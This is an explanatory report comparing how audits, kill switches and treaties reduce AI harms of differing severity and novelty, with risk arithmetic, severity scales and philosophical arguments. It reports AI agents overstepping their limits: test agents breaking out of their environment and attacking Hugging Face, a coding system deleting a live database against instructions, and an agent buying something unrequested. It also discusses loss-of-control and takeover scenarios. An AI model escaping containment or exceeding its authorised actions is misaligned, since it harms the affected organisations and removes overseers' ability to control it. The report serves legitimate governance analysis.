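# How well audits, kill switches and treaties work against AI harms of different severity

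## What do the three measures do, and how are severity and novelty measured?

Audits, kill switches and treaties are often proposed as ways to reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI). An audit is an outside examination of an AI developer or its systems against a stated standard. A kill switch is any technical or legal means of stopping a system quickly. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Many analysts think all three work better against harms that people have already seen and measured, such as fraud, than against severe failures with no precedent, such as an AI system that nobody can switch off any more. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "work", "severe" and "no precedent" mean, and they often leave these terms vague.

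### What each measure acts on

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records and claims, to give assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. It distinguishes auditing from verification, which checks one specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model, and from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or the company behind it. An audit may use both, but it also needs something to audit against and access to non-public material.

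An audit makes a model safer only if a developer, regulator, insurer or customer acts on its findings. Audits mostly serve to prevent harm, and they do so indirectly, when the developer fixes a fault before release or holds the release back.

A kill switch stops a system that is already running. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that the familiar picture of a red button leaves out most of the problem, which is deciding what can technically be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. The law has so far concentrated on the button. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or a similar procedure, and a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 is titled the AI Kill Switch Act.

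Stopping usually limits a harm that has already begun. In July 2026 agents that the developer OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. A stop can also come before any harm occurs. In June 2026 the US government ordered another developer, Anthropic, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, while arguing that nobody had shown any harm. A stop cannot reverse consequences, because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, other people and systems may already have acted on what the system produced.

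A treaty governs the conduct of states, so it affects AI systems only indirectly, when governments agree to it, pass laws and carry out inspections, and companies comply. Its main use is prevention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" that would block training runs above an agreed threshold by controlling chips, computing clusters and supply chains, modelled partly on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons control. This is closer to a treaty than to a kill switch, because a worldwide pause depends on governments agreeing to it. The measures also overlap because a treaty could require audits, or could oblige states to maintain the emergency capacities listed in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), such as the ability to trace which hardware a rogue system is running on. A treaty that required those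 capacities would help to limit harm as well as prevent it.

### Risk, effectiveness and the ceiling

All three are mitigations, which Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, define as actions that reduce the likelihood or the impact of a risk. The definition follows the usual way of splitting risk in two. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the AI Act's definitions, likewise makes risk a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

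risk = probability × severity

Where a harm can turn out larger or smaller, the risk is the sum of that product over all the possible outcomes. The effectiveness of a mitigation is then the share of the risk that it removes:

effectiveness = 1 − (risk with the measure ÷ risk without it)

Take a harm of fixed size that has a 10 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, and a measure that cuts the chance to 4 in 1,000. Effectiveness is 1 − 4/10, or 60%. The remaining 4 in 1,000 is the residual risk:

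residual risk = risk without the measure × (1 − effectiveness)

The ceiling is the highest effectiveness a measure could reach against a given class of harm, however well people carry it out. If the ceiling were 70%, even the best-run version of the measure would only cut a rate of 10 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Lowering the rate further would take a different measure, because more money or diligence would not help.

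A measure can reach 60% effectiveness in more than one way. For example, if it halves the probability of a harm and reduces the damage by a fifth, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original risk remains. Audits and treaties work mainly by lowering the probability, while kill switches work mainly by cutting the damage short. If a harm is complete the moment it occurs, its damage can't be cut short, so a measure can only work by preventing it.

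Effectiveness is also a ratio, so it doesn't measure how large the harm is. Removing 60% of a yearly risk of 10 in 1,000 leaves 4 in 1,000, whether the harm is one lost job interview or a million deaths. In the second case, the expected toll is still 4,000 deaths a year. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) illustrate how the acceptable probability shrinks as harm grows. Regulators might accept an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm but not 95%, and a 1% chance of a serious harm but not 5%. They also warn that any estimate of some AI risks has unacceptably wide error bars. For those risks, the formulas define effectiveness but don't provide a way to measure it.

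### Scales of severity

Severity here means how bad a harm is if it happens. The most detailed scale in recent use comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. It used a Delphi survey, which runs in several rounds so that anonymous experts can see one another's answers and revise their own. For each risk in their field, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the project, publishes the full rubric. It covers ten areas of harm, three of which matter most here.

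| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to noticeable bias |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
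| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Systemic oppression at global scale |

If a risk could do several kinds of harm, the experts were to use the highest level that applied.

The rubric's thresholds for deaths and financial losses do not line up very well. The severe level starts at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million a death, and ends at a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 a death. "Severe" therefore covers a wide range, from an industrial accident to a war. Saeri and colleagues did not intend the rubric to put a dollar value on lives, and they concede that harms on the same level may not be equivalent. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion, but the researchers raised the floor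 to $100 billion after they found in a pilot test that some risks already do more than $10 billion of damage every year.

Other documents set different thresholds for severity. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, uses more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property damage above $1 billion. The MIT and Queensland rubric would rate 51 deaths as only "substantial". Saeri and colleagues mention a forecasting tournament that defined "catastrophic" as 800 million deaths. Sources that disagree about how likely a catastrophe is may define the word differently.

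Severity ratings also depend on whether incidents are counted separately or together, since a scale applied to one incident at a time will rate a large, diffuse harm as many small ones. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined the sexual deepfakes that users made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of roughly 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. They argue that the millions of images together reach 4 or 5 out of 5, although one image might rate 2 or 3. In their own test, however, no single category of harm got past level 3 on the numbered thresholds; distress and loss of dignity don't convert easily into deaths or dollars.

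None of this measures whether a harm can end. Gomez and colleagues treat irreversibility separately from severity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, make a similar distinction in their scale for loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough for their costs to be estimated. They placed those 12 on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard the event is to interrupt, which includes both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting the process the system has set off.

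Their three classes follow from the two axes. A deviation does some harm and is easy to contain. Their examples are a coding system that wiped a company's live database after being told to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard but still possible to contain. Strict loss of control is maximal and permanent, with human extinction as the main example. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion in damage, a figure US security agencies used in 2011 to mark an event of national importance, adjusted for inflation. They classed eight of the 12 scenarios as bounded and four as strict.

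Stix and colleagues could not measure persistence, the second axis, on its own, so they used one estimate of economic damage for both axes. Each scenario's position on one axis therefore fixes its position on the other. They make a good point that a harm can be large but brief, or small but persistent, but their data cannot show such a case.

There is also no agreement on where loss of control begins. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and on a literal reading the wiped database qualifies. The International AI Safety Report, which many governments back, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues would keep the term for cases they class as bounded or strict. By their test, the Hugging Face break-in, in which some 700 AI agents attacked the company,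 was presumably only a deviation, because the company stopped it.

### Novelty as a second axis

Novelty is how much a harm differs from anything people have observed. Three grades are enough for most purposes. A known harm has happened often enough to count cases. A foreseen harm has not happened, but someone has described it well enough to look for it. An unforeseen harm is one nobody has described. Caputo and colleagues expect advanced AI to bring some of these "unknown unknown" risks and want risk management to include an ongoing search for them.

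A harm's grade can change over time. Researchers had predicted that capable agents would work around the controls meant to hold them, and had then reproduced the behaviour in laboratory tests. Perez treats the Hugging Face attack as the first time it happened outside the laboratory. The harm therefore moved from "foreseen" in June 2026 to "known" by August.

A harm can also be partly familiar. The world has long experience of pandemics, but none of a pandemic that someone started with an AI system's help. Hospitals and vaccine makers can draw on that long experience, but it is much less useful to an auditor who has to decide how much a chatbot's advice would help a would-be attacker.

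Four cases show how the axes work together.

| Case | Severity | Can it be interrupted? | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Minor to substantial | Yes, the employer can withdraw it | Known |
| AI-assisted fraud | Often minor for one victim, plausibly severe across a year's victims | Case by case | Known |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Severe to catastrophic | With difficulty, since the pathogen spreads without the AI system | Foreseen |
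| Permanent loss of control | Catastrophic | No, by definition | Foreseen |

Others could defend rating any of these one level higher or lower. The evidence for the novelty column is stronger in the first two rows than in the others. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes data from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, in which 567 of 1,498 incidents involve malicious actors, a category that includes fraud, and 243 involve discrimination or toxic content. These are counts of reports, not rates, but they show that such harms occur. For the pandemic, there are at most related near misses. Gomez and colleagues include an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison that does not spread from person to person, but the escalation rules they were testing discarded it. For misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, Saeri and colleagues note that there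 are no historical base rates.

The unforeseen grade has no row because any case we could name would already be foreseen. Permanent loss of control does not belong in that grade because people have written about it for decades, though the way it came about might still surprise them.

### Why severe and unprecedented are not the same

In the table, the milder harms are known and the worst are foreseen. Much of the literature has the same pattern. The abstract of the MIT and Queensland study contrasts "familiar present-day harms" with "unprecedented and potentially catastrophic ones", as though a harm had to be one or the other. This is because AI has not yet killed a million people, so every AI harm at the top of the severity scale is so far unprecedented. All 12 of Apollo's concrete scenarios are also more severe than any AI harm that has happened.

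Lower on the severity scale, severity and novelty don't always go together. Some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, enough to count as catastrophic on the first draft of the rubric, yet they are familiar enough that someone has calculated their cost. Operator's unrequested purchase was trivial, though it was new at the time.

A hiring tool and a permanent loss of control differ in both severity and novelty. If audits work well on the first and badly on the second, the comparison does not show which difference is responsible. Harms also do not simply become harder to control as they become more severe. Perez finds that existing legal powers to stop a system are weak against catastrophes that unfold too fast for a court or agency to build a record, and also against small harms that somebody would have to interrupt before they accumulate.

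The two faults need different fixes. If an audit misses a harm because nobody thought to test for it, the developer should spend on looking for new ways systems can fail and on recording near misses. A shutdown procedure that takes a day is too slow to stop a harm that takes an hour, even if the same harm has happened fifty times before.

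## Why might governance work better against known harms than against unprecedented ones?

The case for expecting less of audits, kill switches and treaties against unprecedented harms rests on five claims:

1. People improve rules by trial and error, so they need failures to learn from.
2. Nobody can write a standard against a failure that nobody has described.
3. A penalty deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay.
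4. Responding to a harm takes time.
5. Some harms are irreversible.

All five are plausible, but only some of them concern novelty, and people often argue as if they all did.

### Learning from failure

Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* gave an early version of the trial-and-error argument. Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. An existential disaster is one from which humanity could not recover, because it would end the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom argued that people learned to cope with car accidents, epidemics, industrial disasters and wars because these happened many times and left survivors who could adjust. An existential disaster would leave no chance to learn from it and try again. He therefore wanted people to anticipate new threats and accept the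 sacrifices needed to prevent them before anything had gone wrong.

Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, made a similar distinction 23 years later. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the company's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches very skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. For many risks they favour an "observe and mitigate" strategy, in which the developer releases a technology in stages, watches for trouble through monitoring and incident reports, and tightens the safeguards once it knows what goes wrong. They say that rules introduced too early can backfire, and point to airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. For harms big enough to damage humanity significantly, however, they rule out waiting. They call the resulting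 problem an evidence dilemma, because a precaution based on little evidence is more likely to be counterproductive, but conclusive evidence would come too late.

Their contrast mixes severity with novelty. They don't set a threshold for a "severe" harm, but they exclude any harm that happens regularly. A self-driving car crash isn't severe by this definition because human drivers already have fatal crashes regularly. Every harm they call severe is therefore rare or unprecedented, so the comparison can't show whether "observe and mitigate" fails because a harm is large or because it is unfamiliar.

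Mild, new harms suggest that unfamiliarity alone doesn't prevent learning. When OpenAI's Operator made a purchase its user hadn't requested, nobody was badly hurt, and OpenAI could learn from it. The learning just hadn't started before then. People can also learn from severe harms that recur, such as epidemics, though only after great suffering. Learning becomes impossible only when the first case is severe enough to destroy the people or institutions that would have learned from it. Just below that level, novelty and severity both matter, because a first disaster might kill a million people and teach the survivors how to prevent a second.

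People can sometimes learn about a danger without suffering the disaster. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they ruled it out by calculation. The danger was extreme and unprecedented, but they could check it because they had a good theory of nuclear reactions. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Shah and colleagues say researchers are far from being able to analyse a model well enough to certify that all its outputs are safe. They rely instead on continuity, the assumption that AI's general capabilities won't jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually. Developers can then retest their approach at each step and find which assumptions no longer hold. The Hugging Face attack was arguably a chance to learn in this way, because the victim could contain it. But learning from a mild failure helps prevent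 a severe one only if the two are similar, and gradual progress doesn't guarantee that.

### Standards and penalties

A standard can cover a failure that no one has observed, as long as someone can describe it. Shah and colleagues explain how a developer can write one in advance for misuse. The developer works out how an attacker could do severe harm with a model, builds tests for the abilities the attacker would need, and sets a score above which safeguards must be in place. But nobody can write such a test for a failure that no one has thought of. Bostrom included a category for "something unforeseen" in his list of ways the world might end, because he thought it foolish to be confident that people had already imagined every significant risk.

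This claim depends only on a harm's novelty, not its severity, since a standard misses an unforeseen trivial fault as easily as an unforeseen fatal one. The problem is weaker for harms that are foreseen but have not yet happened. Someone can write a standard for them, but there are no past cases to show whether its threshold is right. Shah and colleagues admit that attempts to break a model's safeguards measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, and that relating this to the overall risk needs more research.

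The limit on penalties comes from severity. A company can lose at most everything it owns, and lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof". Suppose a developer is worth $10 billion, and a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the accident would cost $1 billion, the safeguard saves 0.001 × $1 billion, or $1 million a year. The company would have to pay for all the damage, so it has reason to spend up to that much. If the accident would cost $1 trillion, the safeguard is worth $1 billion a year to society. But the company can lose only its $10 billion, so to the company the safeguard is worth $10 million a year. Whenever the harm is larger than the company,

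company's incentive ÷ value of the safeguard to society = company's assets ÷ size of the harm

which here is 1%. Raising the fine changes nothing, because the company could not pay the old one. Compulsory insurance lifts the limit to what insurers can pay, and a regulator can require the safeguard directly instead of waiting to punish its absence. No private party could pay for the worst catastrophes, though, and after some of them there would be no court to sue in.

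A familiar accident that cost $1 trillion would run into the same limit, because novelty plays no part in this calculation. Novelty does weaken liability in other ways. An insurer with no past claims has little basis for setting a price, and a victim may struggle to prove that a new kind of system caused the loss. The calculation also covers only money, but executives may fear prison or dying in the catastrophe as well.

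### Speed and irreversibility

Whether people have time to respond to a harm depends more on how fast it moves than on how severe or new it is. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives the example of a small trading error that triggers a chain of automated responses in financial markets. Such a crash is familiar and survivable, but it can still happen too fast for a human supervisor to stop. On a longer timescale, Shah and colleagues worry that if AI systems come to automate AI research, progress could accelerate until developers have very little calendar time to notice a problem and react. Novelty can slow the response further because people must first work out what is happening, though Hugging Face stopped its attackers before it knew who they were.

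Irreversibility is closer to severity, but the two differ. Every death is irreversible, yet people have learned a lot from road deaths about making roads and cars safer. The important question for governance is whether society can recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes biological survival, the capacities of civilisation and meaningful human agency as three things people could lose in an existential catastrophe. Only extinction is irreversible by its nature. Survivors might rebuild lost industries or win back lost freedoms, depending on what stood in their way. An irreversible harm can't be repaired, but its irreversibility doesn't make it harder to prevent.

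### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that safety measures that are weak against the worst harms could be worse than nothing. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks a bystander for chalk. The chalk is a safety device of a sort because it would improve her grip, but it would only let her climb higher before she falls. A fall from four feet will break a few bones, while a fall from higher up may kill her, so the bystander should refuse.

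Their argument about AI has the same shape and four premises:

1. **Certain failure.** A safety failure will occur.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison.** The expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. **Common decency.** If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

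It follows that nobody should provide the safety measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, since the reasoning seems sound but hardly anyone will accept the conclusion, and they ask the reader to decide which premise to give up.

The middle premises are about what happens on average, so isolated exceptions don't refute them. Someone who falls from high on a cliff may land on pillows, and someone who falls from lower down may land on spikes, but higher falls are still worse on average. The philosophers object only to safety measures that allow the dangerous thing to keep growing. Many measures don't do this. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous over time, and locking a door doesn't produce stronger burglars.

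A footnote narrows the argument further by defining an AI failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The Hugging Face break-in wouldn't count, and neither would any other small failure that people learn from. The definition also doesn't fit the climber example well, because the fall from four feet isn't fatal and so wouldn't count as a failure.

### Can safety outrun danger?

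Optimists reject the first premise because they think people can get good enough at safety to avoid the failure altogether. Cappelen and colleagues reply that ordinary progress isn't enough, because the longer people go without a disaster, the more powerful the AI will be when one comes. Safety has to improve faster than danger grows. If the possible damage rises tenfold, the chance of failure must fall by more than a factor of ten before the expected harm goes down. If the damage has no upper limit, safety must come arbitrarily close to perfect. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to this.

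They call the first obstacle bottlenecking. Every safeguard depends at some point on something fallible, such as the programmer who writes the safety code, the regulator who sets the rule or the device that cuts the power. They think there is realistically a firm limit on how reliable any of these can become.

The perfection barrier is the increasing difficulty of each gain in precision. Hitting a bullseye that takes up a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. A powerful system can do a lot of damage without such precision, even by acting at random.

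Equilibrium fluctuation is an objection to the hope that stronger AI will bring stronger safety measures. Even if safety keeps pace with danger on average, the balance will fluctuate, and a brief lapse is enough for disaster. The later the lapse comes, the worse the disaster will be, because AI will be more powerful by then.

We can test bottlenecking with simple arithmetic. If the cap on reliability leaves a chance *p* of failure each year, and failures are independent from year to year, the chance of at least one failure in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

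| Yearly chance of failure | Over 20 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |

So a cap on reliability makes failure certain only in the very long run, and only if people keep running the risk. Unless the cap is low, failure isn't certain within any period that a government plans for. At least two of the three philosophers seem to accept this. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in replies to critics of a later paper, *AI Survival Stories*, consider failures over thousands of years, a span in which even small yearly risks add up. But they also discuss several ways in which humanity might survive, and they treat the obstacles to giving AI the right goals as reasons to lower the probability of success, without claiming to have proved that the effort will fail.

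Bottlenecking is also less informative about severity than it seems. Inspectors who catch 99% of faults are as effective against an AI-assisted pandemic as against a biased hiring tool if the faults are equally easy to see, but society may be unable to tolerate the 1% they miss when the harm is a pandemic.

There is some evidence that fallible people can prevent severe harm very reliably. Shah and colleagues note that ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, although they add that this partly reflects how high they set the bar for "severe". People achieve this by checking one another's work, and the combined protection from a series of imperfect safeguards can be calculated. The record is less reassuring about deliberate attacks, or about an AI system that works against its developer, because an adversary looks for the weakest safeguard,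 whereas mistakes occur more or less at random.

### Is a later failure always a worse one?

The second and third premises together imply that delaying the first failure is bad, but whether it is depends on what people do with the extra time. Suppose an AI failure today would kill 20,000 people and the same failure in ten years would kill 200,000. If hospitals, power companies and software firms use those ten years to prevent 95% of the damage, the later failure kills 10,000 and the delay was worthwhile. It would not be if they prevented less than 90%. Cappelen and colleagues allow that more powerful AI may help people build better protection, but they still expect the danger to grow faster than the protection. They give no data for either growth rate, though they acknowledge that their replies may rest on empirical assumptions that need further study.

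The argument can hold even if the first premise is doubtful and failure is only likely, not certain. For example, an early failure might be certain without safety measures and kill 10,000 people, while with them a later failure would kill a million with probability *q*. The measures would then do more harm than good, on average, whenever *q* is above 1%, because 1% of a million is 10,000.

However, this comparison counts only the first failure. After a disaster that kills 10,000 people, companies may well keep building AI, and the failure that kills a million can still happen. If the probability of that is *r*, the expected toll without safety measures is 10,000 plus *r* times a million, and the measures are worth having as long as *q* is below *r* + 1%. Their value therefore depends on whether an early disaster would make people stop building AI, or at least change how they build it.

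Cappelen and colleagues call people who look beyond the first failure holists, and they respond to three kinds. One kind hopes that people will learn more from a severe first failure than from a mild one, as a climber learns more from a broken ankle than from a bruise. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same reasoning applies again to every later climb, and that human and organisational bottlenecks limit how fast the lessons can be applied. Holists might also hope that a bad enough failure would end all climbing for good. Cappelen and colleagues find that hope somewhat naive but admit they have no conclusive argument against it.

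Another kind of holist says AI's benefits will outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues find this too speculative to gamble on. An AI system that could cure cancer could also create a horrific virus.

The most troubling holist reply to the paper imagines a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it means the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but it is obviously right because total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. By the same logic, if an AI catastrophe is coming anyway, it is better to prevent smaller disasters on the way. The paper answers that nobody can be so sure of the final catastrophe, since a superintelligent AI might simply ignore humanity. Losing the village might also prompt measures that save the town, and AI that seems safe might attract more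 funding and bring the catastrophe forward. The paper concedes that the matter is complicated. Its answer is in some tension with its first premise but doesn't contradict it, because 10,000 deaths are enough to count as a failure but far too few for an Armageddon.

### Nets, handles and coming down

Cappelen and colleagues use "mitigation" more narrowly than the rest of this report, to mean only limiting the damage from a harmful event that they assume will happen. They accept ordinary measures of this kind, such as antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI system is about to spread. Against a final catastrophe, they expect the same three obstacles in a harsher form, since it is easy to set off harmful effects and nearly impossible to cancel them out.

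They add that damage-limiting measures can backfire by making the timing of failure less predictable. Suppose damage grows with the square of time. A failure certain to come in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If it is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average date is the same but the average damage is (25 + 225) ÷ 2, or 125. This result depends on damage growing without limit. If damage can't exceed 100 units, for example because everyone is dead by then, the uncertain timing lowers the average to (25 + 100) ÷ 2, or 62.5. They doubt that there is a maximum, since an AI system might do worse things to people than kill them.

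The paper's largest concession is to measures that both prevent falls and soften them. Handles fixed to the rock make climbing safer, and the climber can also grab them if she falls. Even if the handles lead her to climb higher, she may still be better off.

An audit can make an eventual AI failure worse if a clean report is what lets a developer scale up to a more dangerous model. It then works like chalk that helps a climber get higher before falling. If the auditor can hold the model back, it is no longer obvious that the audit lets AI become more powerful before it fails, which is the third premise of the argument by Cappelen and colleagues. A kill switch is closer to this second case, since it is also a means of holding a model back. A treaty that pauses the training of more powerful systems fits neither case, because it would stop the climb. One reader who had skimmed the paper made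 this objection on LessWrong, under the post *AI safety a climb to Armageddon*, arguing that the central safety proposal is to pause or halt AI and that the climber is a poor match for it. Cappelen and colleagues might well agree, since they list bans on some research and restrictions on hardware among the policies their argument could support.

### Familiar harms are often governed badly too

Governance often doesn't work reasonably well even against known harms, though the general claim that it works better against them rests on the assumption that it does. The disasters on Bostrom's list, which includes both world wars, are familiar because they kept happening. The AI risks that already cost more than $10 billion a year are also familiar, and they continue to cause damage.

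Governance can fail even against a well-understood harm, and one reason is that the party who should enforce the rule may be the one doing the harm. Kasirzadeh cites a European Parliament report with numerous instances of democratic governments using spyware against their own citizens. More experience of that harm won't make a government keener to police itself. With climate change, the obstacle is that each emission seems minor, so no single emitter has much reason to stop, however well scientists understand the total effect.

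Familiarity with a harm makes good governance possible but doesn't ensure that anyone carries it out. A measure may have the potential to work well against a known harm, yet do little in practice. Comparing results across harms will therefore understate or overstate the advantage of familiarity, depending on how hard people have tried to govern each harm.

### Danger can concentrate political effort

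People may try harder when the stakes are extreme. The US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, and Anthropic says no one had shown a harm by then. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne propose "accident leveraging," in which people who want a ban push for it immediately after an AI accident, when policymakers are most willing to act. They stress that this never means causing accidents.

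Accident leveraging is itself a form of trial and error, so it needs an accident bad enough to frighten governments but mild enough for them to survive. It doesn't help against a danger that leaves no one able to respond after it first occurs. The three philosophers also doubt that alarm in one country would lead others to hold back. If Europe banned AI development, the United States and China could continue and gain a large economic lead.

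Bostrom described why countries may neglect even existential risks. Everybody benefits when someone reduces such a risk, whether or not they helped, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. Countries may also fail to prevent a danger they foresee. Bostrom noted that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway.

### Ordinary harms that add up

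Kasirzadeh thinks known harms may build up into extreme ones, although the arguments so far treat the two as separate targets. On the usual "decisive" view, an existential catastrophe is one abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent AI. On the "accumulative" view, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's related idea of a risk factor, which may not be an existential risk itself but raises the probability of an existential catastrophe. A war might be one if it pushed countries towards weapons of mass destruction.

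Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative picture with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, criminals break into networked household devices, surveillance has made people afraid to speak, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, distrust prevents a coordinated response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The catastrophe results from these harms combined, rather than from any one of them or from a single AI system pursuing it.

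If ordinary harms can accumulate into a catastrophe, governing them lowers the extreme risk too. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the existential risk from AI comes from this accumulative path, and that better rules on fraud, surveillance and cybersecurity would halve that part. The rules would remove 15% of the total risk, even if they did nothing about superintelligence.

Nobody knows the real share, and the scenario doesn't help to estimate it. Its trigger is a simultaneous attack on three continents, which is not an ordinary harm, although Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could be enough once society is fragile. Critics may object that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence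 that shocks spread, but weaker evidence that they are permanent, since the world economy recovered. The contrast with earlier writing is also less sharp than Kasirzadeh suggests, because Bostrom's 2002 list included "whimpers", in which a very advanced civilisation gradually but irrevocably loses what people value.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to build better monitoring, which is fair but doesn't show that the monitoring would work. In a comment on *AI Survival Stories*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises the related difficulty that if risk builds up slowly, no single year of AI development looks alarming enough to justify a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that this is a political problem. They say that in principle a careful decision-maker would take into account that each year's development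 makes the next harder to stop, and would act once the total risk passed an acceptable level, though in practice it is hard to tell when that has happened.

For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. An auditor could find nothing wrong with one developer's model and still miss the danger, which comes from many systems affecting the same institutions at once.

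## What can an audit find, and what does it miss?

An audit has five steps. Someone sets a standard, the auditor gets access to the evidence, runs a test and reports a finding, and then someone acts on it. Each step relies on what people already know about the harm. An audit of a polluting factory is a simple example.

| Step | In a pollution audit | What people must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
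| Standard | A legal limit for each pollutant | Which substances do harm, and in what amounts |
| Access | Samples from the waste-water outlet and the boiler chimney | Where the pollution comes out |
| Test | Laboratory analysis | How to measure the substance |
| Finding | A reading above or below the limit | How far to trust the reading |
| Consequence | A warning, a fine or closure | What would reduce the pollution |

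All five have to work, so the share of a risk that an audit removes is roughly a product:

effectiveness = share of the risk the standard covers × share the auditor can get at × chance that the test detects it × chance that the auditor reports it × share that the response removes

If each of the five factors is 90%, the audit removes 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the risk. If nobody has described the harm, the first factor is close to zero, and the audit removes almost none of the risk, however high the other factors are. The first factor stays slightly above zero because auditors sometimes find one problem while looking for another.

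Severity isn't in the formula but could still affect the result, for example if a company with more to lose tries harder to hide a fault. The formula also oversimplifies by treating the steps as independent, since an auditor who expects nobody to read the report has little reason to test carefully.

### Do auditors report what they find?

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required a yearly outside audit of plants with high pollution potential. The early rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator on 473 plants,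 that checked whether the reports were true. Engineers from independent colleges repeated some of the auditors' measurements.

Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Misreporting was worse for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but Duflo and colleagues put the true share at 59% in a summary of the project, so the auditors were catching about one offender in eight.

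The harm was familiar and people knew how to measure it. The problem was that each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

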